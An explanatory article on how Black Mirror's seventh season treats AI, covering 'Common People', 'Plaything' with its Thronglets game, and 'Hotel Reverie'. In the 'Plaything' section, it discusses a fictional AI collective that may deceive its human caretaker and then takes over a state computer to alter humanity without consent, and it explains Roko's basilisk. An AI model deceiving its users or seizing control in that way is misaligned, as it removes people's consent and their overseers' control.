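# Charlie Brooker on AI in Black Mirror's seventh season: "Common People", "Plaything", Thronglets and "Hotel Reverie"

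## The seventh season and its opening episode, "Common People"

Charlie Brooker is a British television writer and the creator of *Black Mirror*, an anthology series usually about new technology and the people who use it. He told WPR, a Wisconsin radio network, that he began as a cartoonist and drew comic strips for a chain of shops. He reviewed video games for the magazine PC Zone in the late 1990s, wrote about television for The Guardian in the 2000s, and then began making television, mostly comedy. *Black Mirror* started on Britain's Channel 4 in December 2011 and has been on Netflix since 2016.

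Season 6 had a werewolf in it, and a demon. For season 7 Brooker wanted "old school Black Mirror", he told Screen Daily, with gadgets back at the centre. Netflix released the six episodes on 10 April 2025 and asked critics to watch them in a set order, which Den of Geek's *Black Mirror Season 7 Episode 1 Review* gives:

- "Common People": a company keeps a woman alive for a monthly fee.
- "Bête Noire": an executive at a food company finds that the world no longer matches her memory of it.
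- "Hotel Reverie": an actress enters an AI-made copy of a 1940s British film.
- "Plaything": a games journalist in the 1990s grows attached to the digital creatures in a video game.
- "Eulogy": a man steps inside old photographs to recover the face of a woman he loved.
- "USS Callister: Into Infinity": a sequel to a season 4 story about digital copies of office workers inside an online game.

In August, Cormack (2026) reported in *Black Mirror season 8 gets major production update* that filming of the eighth season had begun in the UK.

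Brooker promoted season 7 when interviewers were routinely asking screenwriters about generative AI, software such as ChatGPT that produces text, images or video from a written request. His thinking on the subject is clearest in three episodes. "Hotel Reverie" is about AI in film-making. "Plaything" is about artificial life, software that imitates living things, and Netflix released the episode's game, *Thronglets*, as a real phone game. "Common People" has hardly any AI, but it shows more plainly than any other episode of the season what a company can do to people who cannot live without its machine.

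### How Rivermind works

Brooker wrote "Common People" from a story he devised with Bisha K. Ali, and Ally Pankiw directed it. Mike Waters (Chris O'Dowd) is a welder, and his wife Amanda (Rashida Jones) is a schoolteacher. They have been married for three years and are trying for a baby when Amanda collapses in her classroom. Doctors find an inoperable brain tumour, and she falls into a coma.

Gaynor (Tracee Ellis Ross), who represents a start-up called Rivermind, offers Mike a treatment that replaces Amanda's tumour with synthetic tissue, which the company runs remotely from its servers. The surgery is free, but the connection to the servers costs $300 a month. According to Hatchett (2025), in *Let's Unpack That 'Perfectly Black Mirror Ending' to 'Common People'*, an article on Netflix's promotional site, Gaynor admits at the start that Amanda will sleep a few hours more than she used to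 and must stay inside a coverage area. Gaynor says she became a client herself after an accident.

Mike has every reason to accept. At a launch event for the season that Netflix streamed, Brooker described the invention as "a remarkable bit of biotechnology that looks brilliant" at first but turns out not to be. For a while, Amanda gets her life back.

The first problem is that the out-of-town hotel where the couple spend their anniversaries is outside the coverage area. Gaynor offers them a new tier, Rivermind Plus, which works across North America and costs $500 a month more. Film Stories puts the total at $800 a month, and the couple are only just managing the $300. Amanda is also sleeping longer and longer because, according to Hatchett, the servers are drawing on more of her energy. Mike takes extra shifts to pay the bill, so he is exhausted too.

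Amanda then starts reciting adverts in her own voice in the middle of conversations, with no idea that she is doing it. It happens at work too, which puts at risk her job and the wages that pay for the plan. According to Show Snob, the couple learn that they can stop the adverts only by upgrading to Plus. Hatchett places the adverts after Plus has become the standard tier, but the reviews at Film Stories and Show Snob both place them on the original plan. The shrinking map and the long nights made the service worse for Amanda, whereas the adverts let Rivermind sell her voice, and whatever trust her pupils and friends place in it, to a second set of customers.

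Mike earns the money on a website called Dum Dummies, where viewers pay people to humiliate themselves on camera. He keeps this from Amanda. He wears a mask at first, but later shows his face briefly for a larger sum.

Plus solves the problem only briefly, because Rivermind then introduces a higher tier, Lux, for another $1,000 a month. If that is added to the price of Plus, the monthly bill is now $1,800, six times what Mike agreed to at the hospital. Lux includes an app that adjusts what Amanda feels, with settings such as pleasure and serenity. The couple can't afford the monthly price, so Gaynor tells them about boosters, which provide Lux for a short time at a lower price. Mike buys twelve hours of it for their next anniversary.

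A workmate finds the Dum Dummies videos and passes them round. Mike attacks him, the man is seriously injured in the accident that follows, and Mike loses his job. He and Amanda beg Gaynor for more time, but she refuses. When Mike mentions that they are trying for a baby, she explains that a pregnancy would cost extra.

A year later Amanda is back on the lowest tier. She sleeps sixteen hours a day and spouts adverts for much of the rest. Mike, who has been pulling out his own teeth for an online audience, buys thirty minutes of Lux and turns her serenity up. In that state she tells him it is time for her to die, and asks him to do it while she is "not there". He waits until the half-hour has run out and an advert has started, then smothers her with a pillow. Afterwards he takes a box cutter into the room where he makes his videos, looks into the camera and shuts the door.

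Brooker told Hatchett that Amanda is not really aware of anything while she is advertising, and that for her it is "almost like it's in her sleep". He leaves what Mike does next "slightly up to your imagination". Jones thinks Mike goes to join his wife. She has said that the ending struck her as mean when she first read it, but that she came to see it as an act of love. Both readings fit the plot, but the calm in which Amanda makes her decision is a Rivermind product that Mike has bought by the half-hour. This makes it harder to tell how far the decision is her own than the tender scene suggests.

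In "Common People", Rivermind's system has no aims of its own and, as far as the plot shows, does exactly what the company has set it to do. The episode is about who owns a technology and who sets its price, which fits Brooker's often repeated view that technology is a neutral tool and that people do the damage with it. The couple cannot cancel as they could with a film service, because Amanda would die. After the surgery, Rivermind can therefore change the terms as often as it likes, provided the couple still prefer them to her death.

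"Common People" doesn't have much of a villain. Gaynor is cheerful throughout, and Ross suspects that she uses the company's technology to switch off her own feelings. Ross told Hatchett that Gaynor is "part of the same system that she is perpetuating".

### Where the idea came from

The idea for "Common People" came from podcasts in which the host would suddenly stop to pitch a product, then return to the subject. Brooker combined this with the idea of a person who needs a subscription to stay alive, and he told Hatchett that he expected "a funny one". For some time he had only a comedy sketch, he told Awards Focus, and it became a full story after he talked it over with Ali. He usually follows an absurd premise "to the bitter end", according to The Credits' interview *"Black Mirror" Creator Charlie Brooker on Remaking Reality* (2025).

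The sketch is still visible in the finished episode, mostly in the adverts. Brooker told Glassman in *Charlie Brooker Reveals Black Mirror Will Return* (2026) that he and Jones had talked a lot about the exact tone of the adverts, which had to sound like real commercials while the audience could see "an absence in her eyes".

The other half of the idea came from Cory Doctorow, a writer and technology activist who coined the word "enshittification" for the way online services get worse as their owners extract more from users. He later wrote a book about it, the subject of NPR's *Why the internet sucks (and keeps getting worse)* (2025). On the day the season came out, NPR host A Martínez asked Brooker whether it had any themes new to the series, in an interview that Michigan Public published as *'Black Mirror' creator pulls from reality in dystopian season 7, out now*. Brooker named the decline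 of tech services over time and credited Doctorow with the word for it, though he was not sure he could say it on the radio.

In Doctorow's account, a platform first treats its users well to bring them in. Once they are locked in, it exploits them for the benefit of business customers such as advertisers, and eventually it squeezes those customers too. Rivermind follows the first two stages closely, offering free surgery and then inserting adverts. The third stage is missing, since the story never shows an advertiser complaining about the price. Brooker's summary in the Awards Focus interview was looser. He said that platforms degrade as they chase growth, that users "get squeezed", and that he had a sense everybody was feeling the same pressure.

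Brooker told Martínez about an Amazon Alexa device with a screen, which his household used as an intercom and a digital photo frame. It had recently started to show adverts, and he could not switch them off. "I didn't realize I was buying a billboard for my house," he said. This is close to what happens to Amanda, on a trivial scale. The owner has already paid for something and come to rely on it when the company starts using it for a purpose that wasn't part of the purchase.

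Brooker also described a flight to the United States on which the airline upgraded him at random to business class, where he had never sat before. He marvelled at the big screen, the proper cutlery and the tablecloth, then flew home in economy and was "instantly angry". The story helps explain Lux more than Plus, because Plus relieves pains that Rivermind itself has caused, while Lux gives the couple a few hours of something better than ordinary life and then takes it back. The boosters exist to sell that taste. Brooker connected all this with growing up British and "acutely aware of the class system", which he now sees again in the premium, standard and "rubbish" versions of everything. He granted that tiers could be said to give people more choice by letting them give up some comforts for a cheaper service, but to him they feel imposed, and he finds the constant deciding exhausting.

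Brooker told LADbible that an idea like "Common People" would not have occurred to him when the series began. He wrote its script last, and he thinks it has the "most distilled essence" of *Black Mirror* of the season's six episodes. When Awards Focus asked which episode he would put in a time capsule for 2025, he chose "Common People".

### The joke about Netflix

Netflix itself has price tiers, and the cheapest carries adverts. Viewers immediately noticed the parallel, and Cooper (2025) collected their reactions in *Black Mirror fans stunned Netflix allowed first episode of new series*. One wrote, "The call is coming from inside the house." The reactions ranged from admiration that Netflix had allowed the episode to the view that its presence on the service was bleaker than the plot.

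The trade paper Variety asked Brooker whether the episode was a pot-shot at Netflix. "Almost disappointingly, no," he replied, in an answer Cooper quotes. He said he would like to claim that he and his colleagues were rebels who had sneaked it on, then returned to the podcasts as the source of the idea. His answer explained where the idea came from but did not address Netflix's advertising tier. Martínez gave him an easy opening to discuss it by mentioning subscriptions that come with or without adverts, but Brooker responded by talking about Amazon's Alexa.

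Brooker's denial probably doesn't come from fear of his employer. Season 6 had already made fun of Netflix at length, as a streaming service called Streamberry, and SlashFilm's *How Black Mirror Creator Charlie Brooker Really Feels About Netflix's Feedback* notes that he has said for years that the company is largely hands-off. The denial is also believable because the podcast story appears in more than one interview and explains the oddest thing in the episode. Viewers can still apply the satire to Netflix. *Black Mirror Season 7*, a guide from the independent fan site What's on Netflix, does so in passing, after suggesting that the story could be an allegory of American health care. The health-care reading fits the plot very well, perhaps better than the streaming one, because a patient cannot shop around. But that reading is a critic's, and Brooker's own explanations have been about tech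 services and people under financial pressure.

### Reception

Reviews of the episode were mostly favourable but lukewarm. Rotten Tomatoes counted eight of ten reviews as positive, with an average score of 5.6 out of 10. Den of Geek gave the episode three stars out of five and summed up the mood it sets for the season as "haha wow, life really is a nightmare". Wired ranked it second among the six new episodes, and IndieWire placed it 21st of the series' 33.

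Critics mostly argued about how grim "Common People" is. Proma Khosla of Mashable ranked it the second most pessimistic *Black Mirror* episode and found its nightmare "terrifyingly possible". SlashFilm's *Black Mirror Season 7's Common People Is The Bleakest Episode* ranked it the bleakest, which its critic did not mean as praise.

Ben Rosenstock of Vulture had a more serious complaint, that the episode is "jumbled on a tonal, narrative, and thematic level". Brooker would presumably accept the point about tone, since he says the slide from indie comedy into darkness was deliberate. The thematic criticism is harder to dismiss. The Dum Dummies plot is a separate satire of online cruelty, and it takes up a good deal of the hour. It does show where a man with no savings might find another $500 a month. But it also means that Mike's temper and a workmate with a phone finally ruin the couple, when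 the rest of the script is a criticism of Rivermind's prices.

The episode was nominated for two 2025 Primetime Emmys, the main American television awards, and won neither. Jones lost the award for lead actress in a limited or anthology series or movie to Cristin Milioti of *The Penguin*, according to Michigan Public's *Emmys 2025* (2025). Milioti also stars in the season's "USS Callister" sequel. Brooker and Ali lost the writing award to Jack Thorne and Stephen Graham for *Adolescence*, according to Netflix Tudum's *Emmy 2025 Winners on Netflix*. *Adolescence*, also a Netflix production, beat *Black Mirror* for best limited or anthology series as well.

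## "Plaything" and the Thronglets game

Unlike the machine in "Common People", which does only what its owners set it to do, the software in "Plaything" may have plans of its own. Brooker wrote the episode and David Slade directed it. It is short, at 46 minutes, and unusually close to Brooker's own life. Its main character reviews games for PC Zone in 1994, the year Brooker started out as a games journalist, according to Film Stories' *Black Mirror series 7*.

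### The plot

In 2034 the police arrest Cameron Walker (Peter Capaldi) for trying to steal a bottle from a shop. His DNA matches an old murder case in which an unidentified body was found in a suitcase. Cameron tells his story to a detective, Kano (James Nelson-Joyce), and a psychologist, Minter (Michele Austin).

In 1994 the young Cameron (Lewis Gribben), who is too anxious to look people in the eye, visits the games company Tuckersoft to preview a project by its star programmer, Colin Ritman (Will Poulter). Colin tells him that *Thronglets* is not really a game, since it has no goal or conflict. He says the small yellow creatures on the screen are sentient and that he wrote them to evolve. They already make noises he didn't plan. *Let's Delve into Black Mirror's Ambiguous Ending to 'Plaything'* (Hatchett, 2025) explains that he has disguised them as a game to get funding. When Colin leaves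 the room to fetch his medication, Cameron takes the disc.

At home, Cameron leaves the program running constantly. Lump (Josh Finan), a drug dealer who often sleeps at the flat, shares some LSD with him, and while on it Cameron finds he can understand the thronglets' language. He buys Lump's whole supply. He also buys computer parts because he believes the thronglets have asked for more processing power.

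Cameron's editor wants the review, but Cameron's computer is busy, so he goes to the office to write it and leaves Lump in the flat. At the office he learns that Colin has had a breakdown and wiped the code from Tuckersoft's computers, so Cameron's stolen disc is now the only copy. Meanwhile Lump has gone into the bedroom looking for a lighter and found the thronglets. He thinks they are a game, so he drops rocks on them and sets them on fire. Cameron comes home, hits Lump with a glass ashtray, strangles him, cuts up the body and dumps it in a suitcase.

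The thronglets have seen human violence, and Cameron sets out to prove to them that people can also be good. He spends the next forty years adding hardware for them, until stacks of computers fill the flat. He even operates on himself, fitting a socket in the back of his head so that they can study his brain directly. VODzilla.co's *Black Mirror review* identifies the socket as a PS/2 port, the kind 1990s computers used for a mouse.

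By 2034 a central state computer monitors the country, and the camera in the interrogation room is connected to it. Cameron got himself arrested to reach that camera. Minter persuades Kano to give Cameron a pen and paper, and he draws a symbol and holds it up to the camera. The symbol is code, which the state computer reads much as a phone reads a QR code. Cameron says that this gives the Throng, the creatures' collective mind, control of the computer, and that the Throng will now send out a signal to merge with every human and end conflict. A noise plays over the emergency broadcast system, and people collapse in the police station and across the city. Cameron, still on his feet, smiles and holds out a hand to Kano.

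### Is the Throng real?

TV Obsessive's *Black Mirror S7E4 Recap* offers two interpretations of the episode. Either the thronglets are alive and Cameron has told the truth, or he has been taking LSD for decades and murdered a man over some "knock-off Tamagotchis".

For most of the episode, the second reading holds up well. Almost everything the audience learns about the Throng comes from a murder suspect telling his own story. He first understands the creatures while on LSD, and nobody else in the episode understands them. Colin, the only person who shares his belief, has two breakdowns.

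The last few minutes are much harder to explain as Cameron's delusion. He was a reviewer, and if he is deluded, he must have written, alone, a program that uses a drawing to take over a government computer and makes people across a city collapse. TV Obsessive's critic suggests that people in this world might have brain implants, as they do in some earlier episodes, but concedes that the ordinary explanation ends up feeling less plausible than the fantastic one.

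The Throng is probably real, but Cameron may not understand it. Den of Geek's *Black Mirror Season 7 Episode 4 Review* asks whether he was "just the Thronglets' plaything", and whether the signal upgraded humanity or wiped it out. Cameron knows the Throng's intentions only from what it told him. It depended on him for all its hardware, so it had good reason to say whatever would keep him supplying it. Nothing in the plot rules out that it deceived him, which would make the ending much worse than either of TV Obsessive's versions.

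Brooker told Hatchett that he wanted it to be "a tad more ambiguous" whether the ending is good or bad. He takes for granted that Cameron's signal does something to people and leaves open only whether they should welcome it, so his doubt is narrower than TV Obsessive's. He told Entertainment Weekly that an earlier script showed "people waking up and opening their eyes", so in that version they survived. He said he had been thinking of iPhone software updates, but for humans. The finished episode stops before anyone gets up, so viewers can also conclude that Cameron has just killed everybody.

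The two actors had very different impressions of the episode. Gribben, who plays the young Cameron, thinks Cameron has "enslaved everyone to be peaceful" and compares the result to a dictatorship. Poulter calls the ending open to interpretation and takes the episode's message to be that people should treat others as they would like to be treated. That moral suits the scene with Lump, who torments creatures that he assumes cannot feel. It fits the ending less well, because nobody asks for humanity's consent to the upgrade.

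### Colin Ritman, the basilisk and *Bandersnatch*

Cameron's editor tells him that Colin has wiped the code and was ranting about a "basilisk". Ed Power, a critic at The Telegraph, took this as an allusion to Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment from 2010. It imagines an enormously powerful future AI that punishes only people who knew it might one day exist and did not help to create it. The threat is supposed to give anyone who has heard of the AI a reason to start building it now.

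Power's reading is plausible, since it would otherwise be odd for a programmer to rant about a basilisk, although the scene is set sixteen years before the thought experiment existed. The reading doesn't fit the plot very closely, because Cameron helps the Throng out of love and nobody threatens him. Colin, if he believes in the basilisk, has done what it would punish. What's on Netflix offers a simpler explanation, that Colin realised what he had made and tried to destroy it. That doesn't explain why he let Cameron, a journalist, leave with a copy. The older Cameron believes Colin meant him to take it.

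Colin and his boss, Mohan Thakur (Asim Chaudhry), come from *Bandersnatch*, the interactive *Black Mirror* film of 2018, in which the viewer makes decisions for a young programmer in the 1980s. Colin dies in some versions of the story and survives in others. Brooker told GamesRadar+ that the idea for "Plaything" came first, and that he added Colin once he realised that Cameron would be visiting a games company. The episode isn't a direct sequel. According to SlashFilm's *One Of Black Mirror's Most Popular Episodes Could Get A Proper Sequel*, Brooker planned one called "Banderstruck" but never made it, and he considers all of *Bandersnatch*'s endings equally valid. GamesRadar+ reported that Netflix had scheduled the film's removal for 12 May 2025, about a month after "Plaything" came out.

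Critics were divided about the episode. Den of Geek gave it four stars out of five, one more than "Common People", and TV Obsessive's critic had looked forward to it more than any other episode and was not disappointed. Wired ranked it fourth of the season's six episodes, and IndieWire ranked it 24th of the series' 33. SlashFilm's *Black Mirror Season 7's Plaything Gives Bandersnatch Only Half A Sequel* called it "half-baked" and complained that Colin gets only one scene. The objection is fair because Colin is the only character who could tell the audience what the thronglets are, and the script removes him by having someone else report his breakdown.

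### *Creatures*, the real artificial-life game

Brooker told Hatchett that he drew on the Tamagotchi, the handheld digital pet of the 1990s, and on *The Sims*, a game about running the lives of simulated people. He was interested in how much "parental concern" a person can feel for something a few pixels high. But neither the Tamagotchi nor *The Sims* has much to do with Colin's claim to have made a new form of life.

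A closer model is *Creatures*, a 1996 computer game that Brooker had reviewed for PC Zone. Portside's *Plaything*, a reprint of a Guardian article by the games journalist Keith Stuart, calls it a much more likely inspiration than the Tamagotchi. At a Netflix press event covered in mobilegamer.biz's *Charlie Brooker's Black Mirror game showcases Netflix's new direction* (2025), Brooker had included it in a list of games that *Thronglets* riffs on.

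In *Creatures*, the player looks after small furry animals called norns. Steve Grand created the game at Millennium Interactive, a company in Cambridge. According to a technical report written shortly before the game went on sale (Grand, Cliff and Malhotra, 1996), each norn has a brain of about 1,000 simulated neurons, which are divided into nine groups called lobes and joined by roughly 5,000 connections.

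The largest lobe, with 640 neurons, stores situations. Each neuron fires when a particular combination of up to four things is present, such as an object that is both big and green. Another lobe, with 16 neurons, makes the decisions. Each of these neurons stands for one action, such as "walk west", and the norn takes the action whose neuron is most active.

Norns learn which action suits which situation through a simulated chemistry. Hunger, pain and other drives are chemicals, and the norn feels a drive more strongly as its level rises. Two reactions do most of the work:

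- drive raiser → drive + punishment
- drive reducer + drive → reward

When a norn is hurt, it produces a drive raiser, which turns into more pain and some of a punishment chemical. When it eats, it produces a drive reducer, which uses up hunger and leaves a reward chemical. Reward strengthens the connections that just led the norn to act as it did, and punishment strengthens the ones that hold it back. The drive reducer needs hunger to produce the reward chemical, so a full norn gets no reward for eating. Norns therefore learn to eat when hungry and stop when full, although nobody wrote that rule into the game. The player can also use an on-screen hand to stroke a norn as a reward or slap it as a punishment.

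About 320 genes specify all this. They describe parts, such as brain lobes and chemical reactions, and traits like fearlessness emerge from those parts. When two norns breed, the game splices their genes together, with a few random mutations and sometimes a missing or duplicated gene. After enough generations, a player could own norns whose brains and chemistry no programmer had designed.

Colin's description of the thronglets fits norns quite well. Norns evolve, they do things their maker did not program, and the way the player treats them changes how they behave. They can also learn simple words from the player and teach them to one another. But the Throng is far beyond them. A norn can think about only one object at a time, and its sentences consist of a verb and an object. It shares no mind with other norns, and it senses nothing outside a world about fifteen screens wide and four high.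 A typical computer of the time slowed down badly with more than ten of them. Cameron's extra hardware would have let him run more norns, but they would have been no cleverer unless their genes happened to change.

Grand and colleagues thought someone could plausibly argue that norns were alive, but did not claim it themselves. They had seen norns apparently cooperate to play with a ball, and chase each other out of what looked like "unrequited love". They warned that it was very hard to tell how much of this was genuine and how much came from the observer's tendency to see human behaviour in it. Cameron never seems to have this doubt about the thronglets, and it is the best argument for thinking him deluded.

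Stuart also saw a resemblance between Grand and Colin Ritman. Grand was a programmer who had tired of conventional games and later built a robot orangutan. Film Stories suggests two other models for Colin: Jon Ritman, who programmed *Match Day*, and Matthew Smith, who became famous with *Manic Miner* and then withdrew from public life. The shared surname points to Jon Ritman. Colin first appeared in *Bandersnatch*, seven years before the thronglets, so Grand is more likely to have influenced the game Colin makes in "Plaything" than his character.

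Grand came across the comparison by accident while reading the newspaper. In *Ooh, apparently I'm still alive!*, a post on the website for his current artificial-life project, he wrote that he did not have Netflix, knew nothing about *Black Mirror* and wasn't sure whether anyone had played him. He ended by promising to "try not to kill anyone". A reader replied that Poulter's character doesn't kill anyone, at least not directly.

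### The playable *Thronglets*

Netflix released *Thronglets* as a phone game on the same day as the season. Night School Studio, best known for the supernatural adventure game *Oxenfree*, developed it. Netflix had bought the studio in 2021. Work began in late 2023, when Brooker had finished the script and the episode was in pre-production. Sean Krankel, who co-founded the studio, told mobilegamer.biz that the game took about a year and a half. *How Night School helped Netflix hatch Black Mirror* (Axler, 2025) reports that the game's director, Bryant Cannon, remembered starting only about a year before the release, but Krankel's figure fits the late-2023 start better.

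The two teams swapped notes daily, and the episode took some of its look from the game. Brooker had imagined something between *SimCity* and *The Sims*, with "an AI component". He told Night School not to worry too much about copying the script and said he wanted surprises.

The player starts with one thronglet and must feed, wash and amuse it. If it is happy, it splits in two, and so do its offspring. Seppala (2025), in *Everything You Need to Know About Thronglets, the Black Mirror Mobile Game*, says the game is a simple virtual pet for about ten minutes. After that there are too many thronglets to look after by hand, and eventually there can be more than a thousand. The player collects wood and gems and trades them for apple trees, bathtubs and merry-go-rounds, so that the creatures can look after themselves. Neglected thronglets die, and their bodies stay on the ground.

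The choices then get nastier. At one point the player has to bridge a gap, either by chopping enough wood or, to save time, by using thronglets' bones. Factories process gems faster but poison the land. *Thronglets Isn't What You Think It Is. We're Here to Help* (Seppala, 2025) describes the later stages, in which the thronglets announce that they want to become real and persuade the player to blow up a mountain, with a thermonuclear device as the next project.

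Cameron needs LSD to talk to the Throng, but "we can't ship the game with acid," Krankel said in Polygon's *Black Mirror's Thronglets might not be a template, says Netflix Games lead*. Night School instead used a text box that looks like an old computer terminal, through which the Throng speaks as a single voice. The Throng asks the player questions about subjects such as consciousness and whether love is transactional. On one screen, the player has two buttons, both marked "Yes", to answer whether they accept being "accountable for your Thronglets' growth & evolution".

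The game records these answers and how the player treats the creatures. After each chapter it reports how kind or cruel the player has been, and it ends with a character assessment to share on social media. In the story, the Throng uses this assessment to judge humanity and decide how best to "update" it, so the player does Cameron's job without having volunteered for it.

The real *Thronglets* almost certainly doesn't learn as the fictional one does. Its creatures learn less from the player than norns learned from their owners in 1996. Horror Obsessive's *Connection Comes at a Cost in 'Black Mirror'* (2025) says that the creatures remember what the player does and change their behaviour, but a program can do that by keeping count, and Seppala writes that the game tallies every choice. Cannon described settings that his team could adjust, daily routines for each creature and scripted events,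 but mentioned no neural network or other learning system. The game has a fixed ending, and it runs without an internet connection, so it cannot be sending the player's answers to a chatbot on a server.

Night School also made the game more forgiving than the episode. It tested versions in which thronglets died while the player was away, but dropped them because it didn't want people to give up. Players can switch the game off for the night, which Cameron could never have done, so the creatures have much less of a hold on them than on him.

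In *Black Mirror has a clever new game tied to season 7*, Webster wrote for The Verge that Thronglets might be Netflix's "most interesting licensed game". mobilegamer.biz thought it was a better match for its series than Netflix's earlier *Squid Game* tie-in, which had drawn some brutal reviews.

Netflix closed Night School on 13 August 2026. It was moving its games business towards children's games, party games, story-driven games and titles with "mainstream hooks", according to Shepard (2026), in *Netflix Shuts Down Studio Behind Beloved Narrative Adventure Oxenfree*. Subscribers can probably still play *Thronglets* in late 2026. Netflix's *Black Mirror* (2025), the game's page on the streaming service, was still up in June 2026, and in October Netflix's guide to the game still included an invitation to download it. The guide dates from the game's release, so it is weak evidence on its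 own.

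## "Hotel Reverie" and the AI-made film

"Hotel Reverie" is another story about a person who grows attached to software, in this case a copy of a woman who once lived. Brooker wrote the episode and Haolu Wang directed it. It runs 78 minutes, more than half an hour longer than "Plaything". Wang said in Directors UK's *In my approach to directing, I try to make everything feel alive* (2025) that she had treated its 90-page script as a film.

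### How ReDream works

Brandy Friday (Issa Rae) is a Hollywood star tired of playing victims and sidekicks. Her favourite film is *Hotel Reverie*, a 1949 British romance set in Cairo. In it, a doctor, Alex Palmer, falls in love with Clara Ryce-Lechere, an heiress whose husband is trying to kill her. Dorothy Chambers (Emma Corrin), who played Clara, died of a barbiturate overdose soon after the film came out.

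Judith Keyworth (Harriet Walter) runs the failing studio that made the film. Kimmy (Awkwafina), from the company ReDream, offers her a quick, cheap remake with a modern star. Neither Ryan Reynolds nor Ryan Gosling is available. Brandy agrees to do it if she can play Palmer, the male lead.

ReDream rebuilds the old film as a simulation and makes an AI copy of each character. The information it feeds the system about Clara includes facts from Dorothy's life. Brandy's body stays in the studio, while a small device called a nubbin, familiar from earlier episodes, sends her mind into the film. The other characters take her for Dr Palmer, although she looks nothing like the original leading man. They respond to whatever she does, so the scenes run live, like a play, and the system records them.

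Kimmy and a team of technicians watch from outside and give Brandy spoken prompts. According to Frame Rated's *BLACK MIRROR, 7.3*, they have the studio for only two hours, because a Swedish toilet-paper company has booked it next for a commercial. Brandy can get out only by finishing the story. When she says Palmer's closing line, "I'll be yours forevermore", the credits roll and her mind returns to her body.

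The remake therefore needs only one living performer for one short session. But the characters can react to her, so a mistake by Brandy changes the plot, and she has to fix it from inside the film before she can leave.

### How the remake goes wrong

The first mistake is at the piano. In the 1949 film, Palmer's playing moves Clara so much that she follows him outside. Brandy cannot play, so Clara stays indoors, and the later scenes that depend on that meeting no longer make sense. Rae told Hatchett that she had practised the real piece so that traces of it would survive in Brandy's bad version, but Wang wanted those removed too.

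Brandy improvises to get the plot back on course, which gives Clara more and more unscripted material to respond to. Then Brandy accidentally calls Clara "Dorothy", and Clara begins to remember pieces of the actress's life.

An engineer spills coffee on one of the computers. Every character except Clara freezes, and the producers lose sound and picture. Brandy has nobody to prompt her and no way to reach the final scene. She tells Clara they are in a film. Clara refuses to believe it, walks through the edge of the simulation into a void, and receives the rest of Dorothy's memories at once, including those of Dorothy's unhappiness, her death and her apparent attraction to women. Clara comes back, the two women kiss, and they live together for months among the frozen guests.

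In the studio, less than an hour has passed. The technicians get the computers running and reset the film to the moment before the fault, which erases everything that has happened to Clara since. Brandy remembers all of it and has to carry on acting. In the last scene, the police are supposed to arrive in time to stop Clara's husband from killing Palmer. Instead, Clara shoots her husband and the police shoot her. Brandy holds her, struggles to say the closing line, finally does and wakes up.

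The remake is a hit on Streamberry, the series' stand-in for Netflix. Months later Kimmy sends Brandy a telephone that connects her to a simulated Dorothy, who remembers nothing of their romance and tells her she has "all the time in the world".

### Is Clara's love her own?

While the film is frozen, Brandy asks Clara whether her love for Brandy is real or only a result of how her character was written. Clara has no answer, and the cast disagree about what the answer is.

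In TheWrap's *‘Black Mirror’ Creator, Stars Break Down ‘Hotel Reverie’ Love Story*, Rae said that the love is "real to Brandy" but that it is possible to have "a one-sided love". Awkwafina called it "definitely real". She reasoned that two people who have lost their memories of each other are still the people who could fall in love. Corrin said only that the episode "brings into question what we consider as real". Brooker told TheWrap that after the reset, the character is "75% Clara, 25% Dorothy" and has "a little more agency".

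Brooker's figure describes who she is and doesn't settle whether she loves anyone, but it bears on that question because the two parts of her have different reasons for caring about Brandy. The 1949 screenplay requires Clara to love Palmer, and she takes Brandy for Palmer, but it doesn't require Dorothy to love Brandy. The best evidence that her feeling is more than a script is therefore the months in the frozen film, when no scene is running and Clara knows what she is. The shooting is weaker evidence because, although it isn't in the screenplay, she does it to save the person the screenplay requires her to love.

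A sceptic could reply that ReDream also supplied Dorothy's memories, so the company wrote this second love too, without meaning to. That argument would also count against human love, because nobody chooses the temperament and past that draw them to one person and not another. Whether Clara feels anything at all is a harder question, and the episode assumes that she does. Wang told Directors UK that Clara "becomes human rather than an AI", which Rae seems to doubt. Awkwafina's argument about lost memories only works if Clara was conscious.

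Brooker described the woman on the phone as a version of Clara who "probably has the ability to become Dorothy", and told Hatchett that what happens after the call is open, since ReDream can evidently still send people in. Rae called the ending "happy-ish" in the same article, but was gloomier in TV Insider's *‘Black Mirror’: Issa Rae Reacts to ‘Hotel Reverie’ Comparisons to ‘San Junipero’*. In her view, much of falling in love is sharing memories, but Brandy is now alone with hers and can't tell her friends about them without sounding mad.

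### What does anyone owe Dorothy Chambers?

Dorothy has been dead for more than seventy years when ReDream copies her. Judith, whose studio made the film, agrees to the remake, but as far as the plot shows, nobody asks who might consent on Dorothy's behalf. Dorothy chose to be filmed as Clara, but she never put her private life into the film, and a 1940s star who loved women had good reason to hide it. ReDream's system reveals it to Brandy, a co-star she never met. Kimmy then mails Brandy a working copy of Dorothy as a present, which the episode presents as a kindness.

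The people who made the episode have said little about this. Rae told TheWrap that the technology is a "violation", but she was thinking of the original film-maker, whose careful decisions a studio could now overrule by recasting the lead. Wang came closer to Dorothy's case when she spoke to The Hollywood Reporter and asked what it would mean to use such technology "on real people, on actors" (quoted in Gizmodo's *Black Mirror Director Haolu Wang on the AI Romance in ‘Hotel Reverie’*).

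Film companies already do some of what ReDream does, though they cannot send an actor's mind into a film. Sphere, a Las Vegas venue, has adapted *The Wizard of Oz* (1939) for its 160,000-square-foot wraparound screen. Sphere lists three main techniques. Super resolution sharpens the old image, outpainting fills in the parts of characters that the original frame cut off, and "performance generation" creates new performances for characters who were in a scene but off camera. Engadget's *Google used AI to 'reconceptualize' The Wizard of Oz* gives the example of Uncle Henry, who is in the room but out of shot in a Kansas scene of the original and visible on the bigger screen. No camera recorded that performance, but Uncle Henry cannot depart from the plot as Clara does.

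Orson Welles's *The Magnificent Ambersons* (1942) is a more contentious case. The studio, RKO, recut the film against his wishes, and the removed scenes are lost. A start-up called Fable is trying to recreate them. According to Open Culture's *The Lost Scenes of Orson Welles’ The Magnificent Ambersons* (2026), Fable planned to shoot live actors first and then lay the likenesses of the dead cast over them. ReDream instead keeps the living star's face on screen and uses software to recreate the dead actors.

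Fable's founder, Edward Saatchi, does not have the rights to the film and says he won't try to make money from the result, according to FutureParty. Welles's estate dismissed the project as "a purely mechanical exercise", although it had previously allowed AI imitations of his voice for some commercial uses. *Okay, I'm slightly less mad about that 'Magnificent Ambersons' AI project* (Ha, 2026) reports that Saatchi now calls his failure to consult the estate first "a total mistake".

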